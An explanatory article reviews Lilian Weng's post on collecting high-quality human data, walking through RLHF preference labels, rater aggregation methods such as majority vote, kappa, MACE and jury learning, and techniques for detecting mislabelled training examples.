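# Lilian Weng's "Thinking about High-Quality Human Data"

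## What the post argues, and what human data is

Lilian Weng's *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data* is a long blog post about how to get reliable labels from people for training AI models. Weng published it on 5 February 2024 on Lil'Log, where she has kept her learning notes since 2017 (*Welcome to Lil'Log*). The post reviews other researchers' papers and reports no experiments of its own. Weng confines her argument to the opening paragraph, where she says that collecting labels from people needs care and that researchers would rather work on models.

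Weng wrote the post while working at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She joined in 2018 and later led the safety systems team, which builds safeguards for the company's models. She left in November 2024 as vice president of research and safety, according to AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. She then co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026 she returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, as Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026).

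### One preference pair, from the rater's screen to the trained model

Human data here means the labels, ratings, comparisons and written answers that people produce for training or testing a model. A rater is a person who labels data. Some of this work is as simple as labelling a photograph "dog". The labelling that most directly affects how a chatbot behaves is done for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly.

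Suppose a user asks whether her grandmother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for a sore back. A language model writes two answers. Answer A is that ibuprofen is fine at the normal dose, since pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Answer B is that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and that she should ask a pharmacist about an alternative. A rater sees the question with both answers and chooses B. The question, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

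Developers collect many thousands of such pairs and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In the usual method, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater would choose B:

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula then gives B a 38% chance of being chosen, although the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choice more probable, which raises B's score and lowers A's. When B's score reaches 1.5 and A's falls to 0, the predicted chance of B is 82%.

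In the last stage, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't read most of these answers. The reward model takes their place, so whatever it learned from their clicks, good or bad, now applies to questions they never saw.

A rater who had never heard of warfarin might well have clicked A, which is shorter and more reassuring, and the same arithmetic would then have raised the dangerous answer's score. One such click among thousands does little harm, but a bias that many raters share, such as a preference for confident answers, is more serious because the reward model will learn it as if it were part of what makes an answer correct.

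Weng remarks in passing that RLHF labelling "can be constructed as classification format", and much of her post depends on this. Classification means sorting items into a fixed set of categories. A rater who must choose between A and B is sorting each pair into one of two categories, or three if ties count. Researchers studied noisy labels in classification for decades before anyone trained a chatbot, and their methods for combining votes and spotting mistakes carry over to preference pairs. However, choosing B does not record how much better B was, and "B" is only a position on a screen, whereas "dog" means the same thing in every photograph. Written answers, which are also human data, do not fit the classification format at all.

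### The argument

Weng begins by calling high-quality data the fuel for training deep learning models, and says that most labelled data for specific tasks comes from people. She grants that machine learning techniques can improve its quality, but her central claim is that "fundamentally human data collection involves attention to details and careful execution". She adds that the research community knows how valuable good data is, but "somehow we have this subtle impression" that everybody would rather do the model work than the data work.

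Weng calls her claim about the community an "impression" and supports it with a quotation from a single paper. The post can fairly be read as treating data work as a core research skill in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, though Weng doesn't say this herself. She names RLHF labelling "for LLM alignment training" as a main use of human data, several of her examples concern rating toxic or unsafe text, and she was working on safety at OpenAI at the time. But she never ranks data work against other skills, and she gives no measurement of how much more careful labelling improves a model.

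Weng puts careful execution first, but she gives it only a handful of sentences and spends nearly all of the post on algorithms. A reader who wants to know how to write guidelines or train raters will learn little from the post.

### The study behind the quotation

The line about model work comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems for uses where failure can hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis, road safety, crop disease and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The title quotes one interviewee, who worked on healthcare in India.

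The team set out to document "data cascades", problems in the data that go unnoticed early on, compound, and do their damage much later. A model for detecting eye disease, trained on clean images, failed in use because of small specks of dust. Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. Some cascades took two or three years to surface.

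The researchers traced them to four causes, which overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The most common, at 54.7%, was the messiness of the physical world. Cameras shift in the wind and sensors drift, and models trained on tidy data then fail. A lack of expertise in the subject accounted for 43.4%. One team predicted where poachers would strike, and learned that most past attacks were missing from its data only after patrollers objected. Conflicting rewards accounted for 32.1%. Nurses, farmers and patrollers had to collect data on top of their normal work, often for no extra pay, and a few field workers made data up. Poor documentation between organisations accounted for 20.8%. A robotics project, for example, lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format.

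Sambasivan and colleagues found that lopsided incentives lay behind these problems. New models bring publications and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and seldom rewarded. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. University courses used clean practice datasets and did not teach students how to train raters or design a labelling task.

The study is good evidence that people who know the value of data still neglect it when nobody rewards them for it, which is Weng's point about the community. It is weaker evidence about the labels used to train chatbots. The interviews date from mid-2020, the failures are self-reported, and the researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts. Many of the failures involve sensors and lost records, not human raters. The closest parallel comes from an interviewee in India whose model was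 trained on insurers' past decisions on claims. He estimated that 10 to 15% of those decisions were wrong, and saw no way to go back and correct them.

### Three steps of collection

Weng divides the work into three steps, the first of which is task design. The aim is to make the job clearer and less complex. She notes that detailed guidelines help, but very long ones are useful only to raters with a good deal of training. In the warfarin case, an instruction to pick "the better answer" leaves open whether better means safer, friendlier or more complete. Two conscientious raters could choose different answers because they interpreted "better" differently.

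Then the team has to choose and train its raters. Weng asks for people whose skills match the task and who label consistently. She says they need training sessions, then regular feedback and calibration so that their standards don't drift apart. A rater may not know that warfarin thins the blood, and even a clear guideline won't help if its author didn't think to include that fact. The team therefore has to decide whether to pay for raters with medical knowledge to handle medical questions.

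The last step is collecting and aggregating the labels, where Weng sees the most room for machine learning. Several raters label the same item, and a procedure merges their answers into one.

### Why pooling works

Weng's oldest example comes from Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), which analyzed a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198 lb.

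Those famous figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb, 11 lb above the true weight of 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, matched the true weight exactly.

The reason is simple to write down. Treat each guess as the true weight, plus an error *b* that the whole crowd shares, plus a personal error that varies from one guesser to the next with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the mean of *n* guesses is

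b² + σ²/n

As the crowd grows, the second term shrinks while the shared error *b* stays the same size. Wallis reports that the Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the personal errors would average out to about 28 lb with five guessers and roughly 2 lb with 787 (62 divided by the square root of 787). The shared error at Plymouth happened to be close to zero.

Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that Galton had misjudged the crowd's expertise. Such contests were popular in Cornwall, and he suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living. If he was right, Galton's ox contest supports choosing raters well as much as having many of them.

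The same logic holds for a choice between two answers. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because the wrong answer is more soothing, the majority is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

### Ten gold questions

*Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) tried pooling on a task much closer to RLHF. Computational linguists had already ranked the output of 11 translation systems on German news. Callison-Burch had non-experts rank the same output on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each screen showed a German sentence, a professional translation and five machine translations to rank from best to worst. Five raters completed each screen, and the work cost $9.75 in total.

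He then broke the rankings into pairs and counted how often two people agreed on whether A was better, B was better, or the two were tied. By chance alone, they would agree one third of the time.

| Whose judgment | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| One non-expert | 41% |
| Five non-experts, equal votes | 53% |
| Five non-experts, weighted votes | about 58% |
| Another expert | 58% |

The weighting matters because the raters varied so much in quality. The person who completed the most screens agreed with the experts about as often as random clicking would. Callison-Burch tried two ways to weight them, which worked about equally well. One weighted raters by how well their first ten judgments matched the experts', which amounts to a test on gold questions (items whose right answer is already known). The other used no answer key and weighted raters by how often they agreed with the rest of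 the crowd.

So the gold questions added nothing here. They would have helped if most of the crowd had made the same mistake, because weighting by agreement would then have given more weight to the workers who made it.

On a harder task, the quality of the results depended heavily on how the work was designed. Callison-Burch asked for new translations and forbade translation software, but many people pasted in its output anyway. He had to pay a second group to identify the machine-translated sentences, and he dropped anyone whose work that group flagged 30% of the time or more. After this filtering, the Spanish, German and Chinese translations scored within the normal range of professional ones.

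Ten gold questions are enough to catch raters who click at random, but too few to measure an honest rater's accuracy reliably. On questions with two options, a random clicker gets eight or more right about 5% of the time, so a pass mark of eight stops nearly all of them. It would also reject about a third of the raters whose true accuracy is 80%. That is a reason to weight raters' labels by their results, or to keep mixing gold questions into the work long after the first day.

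Gold questions are also harder to write for preference pairs, because each needs an answer that nobody seriously disputes. The warfarin pair qualifies, since any pharmacist could settle it, but a pair of polite refusals that differ only in tone does not. A gold set for preference raters will therefore lean towards easy, factual pairs, and a rater can pass it while being erratic on the close calls that make up much of the real work. A team can include close calls by specifying in its guidelines which answer should win, but those gold questions then measure how faithfully raters follow the guidelines.

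## Combining raters' labels, and when their disagreement is valid

The simplest way to merge several raters' labels is a majority vote, in which the most common label wins. If three of five raters mark a chatbot's answer as unsafe, the dataset records "unsafe", just as it would if all five had. An illustration in Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* shows two examples with the same majority label, although raters favored "toxic" much more clearly on one of them. A majority vote also counts a careless rater's label as much as a careful one's.

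When nobody knows the right answers, the usual remedy is to weight raters by their agreement with the crowd, as Callison-Burch did. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of other raters who gave the same label. It can overstate raters' reliability, because two raters who label at random will still agree often if both favor the same label.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

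κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two raters each label 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. Their kappa depends heavily on how many answers they mark unsafe:

| | Each marks 10 unsafe | Each marks 50 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| Both say safe | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
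| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the left-hand column, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so 90% is only modestly better than chance. Most of the agreement comes from answers that both raters found harmless. When one rater marks an answer unsafe, the other agrees only half the time, compared with nine times in ten in the right-hand column. Unsafe answers are often rare, but a safety team most needs to get them right, so 90% overall agreement is a poor measure of how well raters agree on the answers that matter most.

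Kappa is less useful for judging individual raters. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) compared several measures with raters' true accuracy on tasks where experts had supplied the answers. In one task, raters chose which sense of a word a sentence used. Nearly everyone was right, and a few labels dominated. Raw agreement had a 0.81 correlation with true accuracy, but kappa's was only 0.13 because kappa overcorrected for chance. Hovy and colleagues also warn against using any agreement score to decide whom to drop, because removing the rater who agrees least always raises the score, and the method has no rule for stopping before only one rater is left.

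### Estimating who answers at random

Their alternative, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), estimates the correct labels and the raters' reliability together, without an answer key. It assumes that labels come about in three steps:

1. Each item has one true label, and before anyone votes all labels are equally likely.
2. On each item, a rater answers in earnest with probability θ (theta), which differs from rater to rater. A rater who answers in earnest always gives the true label.
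3. Otherwise the rater is "spamming", and picks a label from a personal distribution that ignores the item. Someone who always clicks the first button has the whole distribution on that button.

Suppose three raters have θ of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, there are two labels, and random answers split evenly. A rater with θ of 0.9 is right 95% of the time, since half of the random answers are right by luck, and a rater with θ of 0.3 is right 65% of the time. The first rater marks an answer unsafe and the other two mark it safe. Majority vote gives "safe". In MACE, the two possibilities have these weights:

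- unsafe: 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116
- safe: 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021

The probability of "unsafe" is therefore 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021), or about 0.85. Five of the weaker raters would all have to say "safe" to bring it below one half. Weng describes the last step as a majority vote weighted by θ. This is a fair approximation, but it can give a different answer from the full calculation. With four weak raters against the strong one, the weighted vote is 1.2 to 0.9 for "safe", while the full calculation still gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.61.

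Nobody knows θ in advance, so MACE estimates it by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two calculations. Starting from random guesses for the raters' parameters, it first calculates how probable each label is and the probability that each rater answered in earnest. In the example, that second probability is 0.80 for the first rater and 0.07 for each of the others. MACE then averages it over all of a rater's items to get a new θ, re-estimates how each rater behaves when spamming, and repeats both calculations. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the solution that made the observed labels most probable.

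On real data, MACE's gain over majority vote was small. Accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 93% to 94% on judging the order of events. On the word-sense task, both methods reached 99%. The advantage was larger in simulations where most raters were spammers. MACE also shows which labels are doubtful. Keeping only the 90% of items on which it was most confident raised accuracy on the first two tasks to 95% and 97%.

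MACE assumes that an earnest rater is never wrong, though Hovy and colleagues concede that no such rater exists. The assumption keeps the model simple, but it means MACE can't account for honest mistakes or honest differences of opinion. Like weighting by agreement, MACE also rates the wrong people as reliable when most of a pool shares a mistake. Gold questions help because MACE can treat their known answers as fixed and adjust its reliability estimates to match.

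### When an item has more than one right answer

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that every item has one correct label. They asked people to read medical sentences and say how two highlighted terms were related. One sentence said that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, which are used in medical scans, showed signs of a fibrosis. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell which the sentence expressed. Another sentence said that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so. Raters disagreed on that sentence but were unanimous on one that called antibiotics the first-line treatment. Their disagreement could therefore be used to measure how clear each sentence was,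 and a majority vote would have discarded that information.

Aroyo and Welty also doubt the usual remedies for disagreement. They found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because raters had to make choices they did not believe in. Medical experts were no more accurate overall than the crowd (79% against 81%), partly because they marked relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state them. The spread of answers stabilized only with about 15 raters per sentence, far more than the three to five that most datasets use.

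Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", a much stronger claim than their examples support. The examples show that some sentences are vague and some categories are badly drawn. But taking warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding no matter how a crowd votes. Aroyo and Welty also don't treat all disagreement as informative, since they label a worker low quality if he consistently disagrees with both the crowd and every other worker.

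In a 2024 review, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out that raters disagree even on seemingly factual tasks, such as deciding whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white raters, whose views are then treated as everyone's. They also concede that a team loses its main tool for catching bad work if it stops treating disagreement as error. One remedy they mention is to include gold questions with clear-cut answers.

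In 2021 Röttger and colleagues treated the dispute as a choice a team should make before collecting labels. Weng's post on Lil'Log describes the drawbacks of each option. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one fixed standard. A guideline might tell them to mark a joke as offensive whenever it mocks someone's religion, even if they disagree. Disagreement between raters then signals a mistake or a gap in the guideline, so quality is easy to check. However, good guidelines are expensive to write and never complete, raters need training to apply them, and the labels don't show what people actually think. In descriptive labelling, the team asks raters whether they personally find the joke offensive. The answers show where opinion divides, but the team can no longer use disagreement to judge its raters, and the labels are unsuitable for training a model to follow one preset rule.

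Plain RLHF mixes the two approaches. The reward model's single score suits a prescriptive standard, but asking raters to pick "the better answer" invites personal opinion. A team that hasn't decided which it wants can't tell whether a split vote reflects a rater's mistake or a difference of opinion.

### How far experts and the crowd differ

The choice matters more for some topics than for others. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) studied 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Trust and safety specialists gave each conversation one label, and 104 crowd raters from varied backgrounds each judged all 350. The correlation between the crowd's average judgment and the specialists' label ranged from 0.96 for violence and gore to 0.25 for personal topics. Weng calls these figures agreement rates, but a correlation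 measures whether two sets of judgments rise and fall together, so 0.25 does not mean the two groups agreed a quarter of the time. Both topics had fewer than 15 conversations, so these two figures come from very small samples.

The overall comparison is more solid. The crowd's majority and the specialists disagreed on 34% of all conversations: the crowd said safe and the specialists said unsafe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. For example, the specialists marked an exchange about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. The two groups agreed least on violations of the company's own policies. That disagreement reflects a difference in knowledge, and clearer guidelines could reduce it.

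Other differences seem to come more from raters' experiences. When a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great!", 71% of Black raters marked the conversation unsafe, as did 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of white raters. A majority vote among white raters would have recorded it as safe. Across the whole dataset, though, most differences between demographic groups were small enough to be due to chance.

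### Filtering out spammers without filtering out opinions

If some disagreement is valid, a filter that removes unusual raters may remove reliable ones. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on the same 350 conversations, this time including 19 raters whom the dataset's creators had flagged as unreliable. They also used a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them flagged. They ranked the raters by MACE's θ, by average kappa and by CrowdTruth, a scoring system that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work, and removed the lowest-ranked raters step by step.

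The filters did best when they removed only 2 to 4% of raters. On the chatbot conversations, that meant removing about five people at most and keeping most of the 19 flagged raters. On the survey, no filter sorted spammers from genuine raters more accurately than keeping everyone did. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters and generally reduced the variety of answers. CrowdTruth reduced variety fastest, although it was designed to respect disagreement.

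Fleisig and colleagues attribute the failure to a wrong assumption about how spammers behave. All three filters worked well on simulated raters who clicked at random. But most of the flagged raters had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. On a subjective task, a rater who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with others more often than a thoughtful dissenter does.

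This evidence is limited, since only two of the 22 datasets the researchers considered had the records they needed. Giving identical answers throughout was also one of the reasons for flagging raters on the chatbot conversations, so the recognisable spammers there would be expected to be repetitive. And MACE normally reduces a rater's weight instead of removing the rater, which the researchers did not test. Still, the result is a strong reason not to discard a tenth or a quarter of the raters in a pool for disagreeing with the rest.

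### Separating slips from stable opinions

A better way to tell whether a label is a slip is to compare it with the rater's own usual answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain why classifiers that detect toxic comments or misinformation often score highly on standard measures but disappoint the people who use them. Its method estimates how often raters depart from their usual answers and works out what the labels would have been without those departures.

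Suppose 100 raters judge two comments, and repeated questions show that a rater gives something other than her usual answer 10% of the time. Ten raters call the first comment toxic. Slips alone would produce that number if all 100 thought it harmless. On the second comment, 34 raters say toxic. If *q* is the share who really hold that opinion, then

0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.34

which gives *q* = 0.30. So 30 people have a stable objection to the second comment, and nobody has one to the first.

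Suppose a classifier calls both comments harmless. It scores 100% against the majority vote. Against the raw labels, it scores 90% on the first comment and 66% on the second, an average of 78%. Against stable opinions, it scores 100% and 70%, an average of 85%. The correction stops penalising the classifier for the raters' slips but still counts the 30 people who object. No classifier that gives everyone the same answer could score higher than 85% against stable opinions on these two comments, so reporting 100% leaves out a disagreement that users will notice.

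The calculation assumes that raters slip equally often on every item, but they probably slip more often on close calls. It also treats any stable answer as an opinion, even when the answer is factually wrong, as when a rater always picks the reassuring but incorrect answer about ibuprofen.

Other researchers train models that preserve raters' separate opinions. Davani and colleagues trained one model with a separate output for each rater and merged the outputs only at the end. On a hate-speech dataset, this worked better than training on the majority vote. For jury learning, Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater would label a comment, using the text and the rater's identity and demographic characteristics. It predicted individual raters' labels more accurately than a model that ignored who was rating. Whoever deploys the model specifies the makeup of a jury, such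 as half women. The system then repeatedly draws jurors who fit, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

Jury learning requires someone to decide openly whose opinions should count, whereas under a majority vote this depends on who happened to sign up for the work. Its weakness is that group membership may not predict people's opinions well. The 2024 review by Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cites hate speech research in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation individually did little to predict disagreement.

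### Inconsistent raters in alignment data

All of these methods assume that a rater has an opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this assumption for two datasets of the kind used in alignment. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and some saw the same answer more than once. One rater who saw "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

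They then asked whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. They used a different measure of consistency, which compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

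The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation with panels of five raters, in which the filter removed everyone above the median for inconsistency. That is half the pool, ten times the share that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found safe to remove. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts yield 18.6%, which may combine both.

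The measure is also open to question. It treats a rater who scores every request about weapons at 90 as more consistent than one who gives 5 to a history question and 95 to bomb-making instructions, although the second may be the better judge. The flipped verdicts show that the filter made the standard stricter, so a team that applies it is changing its policy on harm as well as cleaning its data. They do not show that the filtered labels are more accurate, and the researchers say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

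Repeating questions is a safer way to decide which raters to remove, because it does not penalise a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of items twice, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. But a spammer who always clicks "safe" would pass this test, so a team would still need some gold questions whose right answer is "unsafe".

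## Finding wrong labels from a model's training

Anthropic-HH is a public dataset of about 161,000 preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, and many researchers have trained reward models on it. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 randomly chosen pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The labelers could prefer one answer or call both good or both bad. In about 25% of pairs, the majority preferred the answer that the original rater had rejected, and in another 25% they judged both answers bad. In one reversed pair, a user asked what a couple could do on a date besides board games. The original rater had chosen an answer that kept talking about board games over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

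With only 160 pairs, the share of reversals in the full dataset could be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, allowing for chance alone. Even the low end is well above a few percent, at least by these three people's standards. The range doesn't show how many reversals are mistakes, because the relabellers used their own judgment of what "better" meant and agreed only moderately (a multi-rater kappa of 0.46). Mislabelling explained only 2% of their disagreements with one another. Most of the others came from subjective questions, or from differences over which criteria mattered and how strictly to apply them.

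In a second check, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, had people examine 100 random pairs from the same dataset and found 13 mislabelled and 18 tied. The difference between this 13% error rate and the earlier 25% is larger than chance would usually produce, so the measured rate depends partly on who is checking and which pairs they see.

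Having three new raters judge every pair would require nearly half a million judgments. The last part of Weng's Lil'Log post covers an option that takes less work, which is to train a model on the labels and use it to pick out the suspicious ones.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had been given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

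Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. Upweighting an example *z* means adding a small extra weight ε to its loss. The best parameters then shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on *z* changes with a small change in each parameter. It has a minus sign because upweighting *z* moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the current parameters, and so how tightly the whole dataset constrains them. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the parameters move less where the dataset constrains them more tightly.

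Deleting *z* is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula estimates the effect without retraining. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a second example gives the effect on that example. To look for bad labels, the second example is *z* itself. Deleting *z* raises its own loss by roughly

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / n

Removing a training example *z* changes little if its label is correct, because similar examples support the same prediction. If the label is wrong, removing *z* sharply raises the loss on it, because the model had fitted that label mainly by training on *z*.

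The simplest case is a model with one parameter, fitted to five ratings of the same answer: 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. If the loss is half the squared error, the best fit is the mean, 3, and H equals 1. The formula predicts that deleting the 7 would raise the loss on that rating by 4²/5 = 3.2, and that deleting one of the 2s would raise the loss on that 2 by 1²/5 = 0.2. Refitting the model after each deletion gives the actual increases, 4.5 and 0.28. Both estimates are too low, but the 7 still stands out.

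The Hessian is the bottleneck because it has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building the full Hessian by computing only its product with a given vector, which takes much less computation. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian layer by layer with much smaller matrices, which let them apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

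Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For deeper networks, Basu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, according to Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking suspicious labels than for predicting the effect of deleting them.

### Watching the model learn

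Another group of methods needs only the predictions a model makes during training. These methods compare predictions across epochs (passes through the training data).

Data Maps (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) records the probability that the model gives to an example's assigned label after each epoch. The mean of these probabilities is called confidence, and their standard deviation is called variability. An example with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 has a confidence of 0.11 and a variability of 0.02. The model never learned to predict that label, so the example is "hard to learn" and likely mislabeled. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.54 and a variability of 0.27, which makes it "ambiguous".

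To test this, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence and slightly higher variability. The researchers then trained a simple detector on equal numbers of flipped and clean examples, using only confidence as input. Weng asks why they left out variability.

Toneva and colleagues (2019) counted forgetting events, in which a model misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the previous time the example appeared in training. Examples with wrong labels were among the most often forgotten, as were images with uncommon features. The count alone misses some wrong labels, because an example that the model never classifies correctly can't be forgotten.

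In the Lil'Log post, Weng mistakenly calls the forgettable examples "redundant", then reports that the *unforgettable* ones can be removed without harming performance. The unforgettable examples, which the model learns once and retains, are the redundant ones. A reader who removed the forgettable examples instead would lose unusual images along with the mislabeled ones.

AUM (area under the margin) comes from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. It uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each category before converting them to probabilities. The margin is the assigned label's logit minus the largest of the other logits, and AUM is the average margin over all epochs. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a bird "dog":

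| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | |
| Bird logit | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
| Margin | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Other bird photographs push the network towards "bird", while this photograph's own label pushes it towards "dog". By the fourth epoch the network has memorised the wrong label, so its latest prediction doesn't reveal the error, but the average margin is still negative because of the earlier epochs.

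A cutoff of zero would flag too much. When Pleiss and colleagues mislabelled 40% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative AUM. They set the cutoff by planting errors of their own:

1. From *N* images in *c* categories, pick N/(c + 1) at random and move them to a new, fake category. With 45,000 images in ten categories, that is about 4,090.
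2. Train the network for about half the usual time, before it starts to memorise difficult examples, and record every image's AUM.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the planted images' AUMs.
4. Flag every other image whose AUM is at or below that value.

Nothing in the planted images supports the fake category, so the network can fit them only by memorising them, as it would a real labelling error. Assigning them to an existing category would be less reliable, because some might get their correct label by accident. A second run plants different images and checks the ones planted in the first.

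Iterative noisy cross-validation (INCV), from Chen and colleagues in 2019, splits the dataset in half at random and trains a model on one half. It then treats a label in the other half as clean if it matches the model's prediction. The model never trained on those labels, so it can't have memorised them. Repeating the process adds more examples to the trusted set and removes more suspect ones.

Pleiss and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, after giving some of the images random wrong labels. These are the error rates on test images, in percent:

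| | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 80% wrong | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong | CIFAR-100, 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all labels | 25.0 | 83.4 | 50.4 | 91.8 |
| INCV | 10.5 | 46.7 | 41.4 | 76.3 |
| AUM | 9.8 | 45.6 | 34.5 | 68.3 |
| Training on correct labels only | 9.0 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 55.1 |

With 20% of labels wrong, AUM recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly better than training on all the correctly labelled images, which suggests that it also removed some correctly labelled images that were unhelpful. A lower test error therefore doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong. Removing 13% of the images from the original CIFAR-100, with no added errors, cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

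Random errors are also easier to find than the ones people make. Raters tend to confuse similar categories, such as wolves and huskies, and similar images may be mislabeled in the same way. All the methods that Pleiss and colleagues compared did worst at identifying errors when there were few errors and many categories.

### Hard examples look like errors

All of these methods flag labels that a model would not predict from the rest of the data. They catch wrong labels, but also rare dog breeds, difficult questions and items on which careful raters disagree for good reasons. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that models trained on the ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples did better on unfamiliar kinds of test data than models trained on the full dataset. A team that deletes every flagged example may end up with a model that handles only ordinary cases well.

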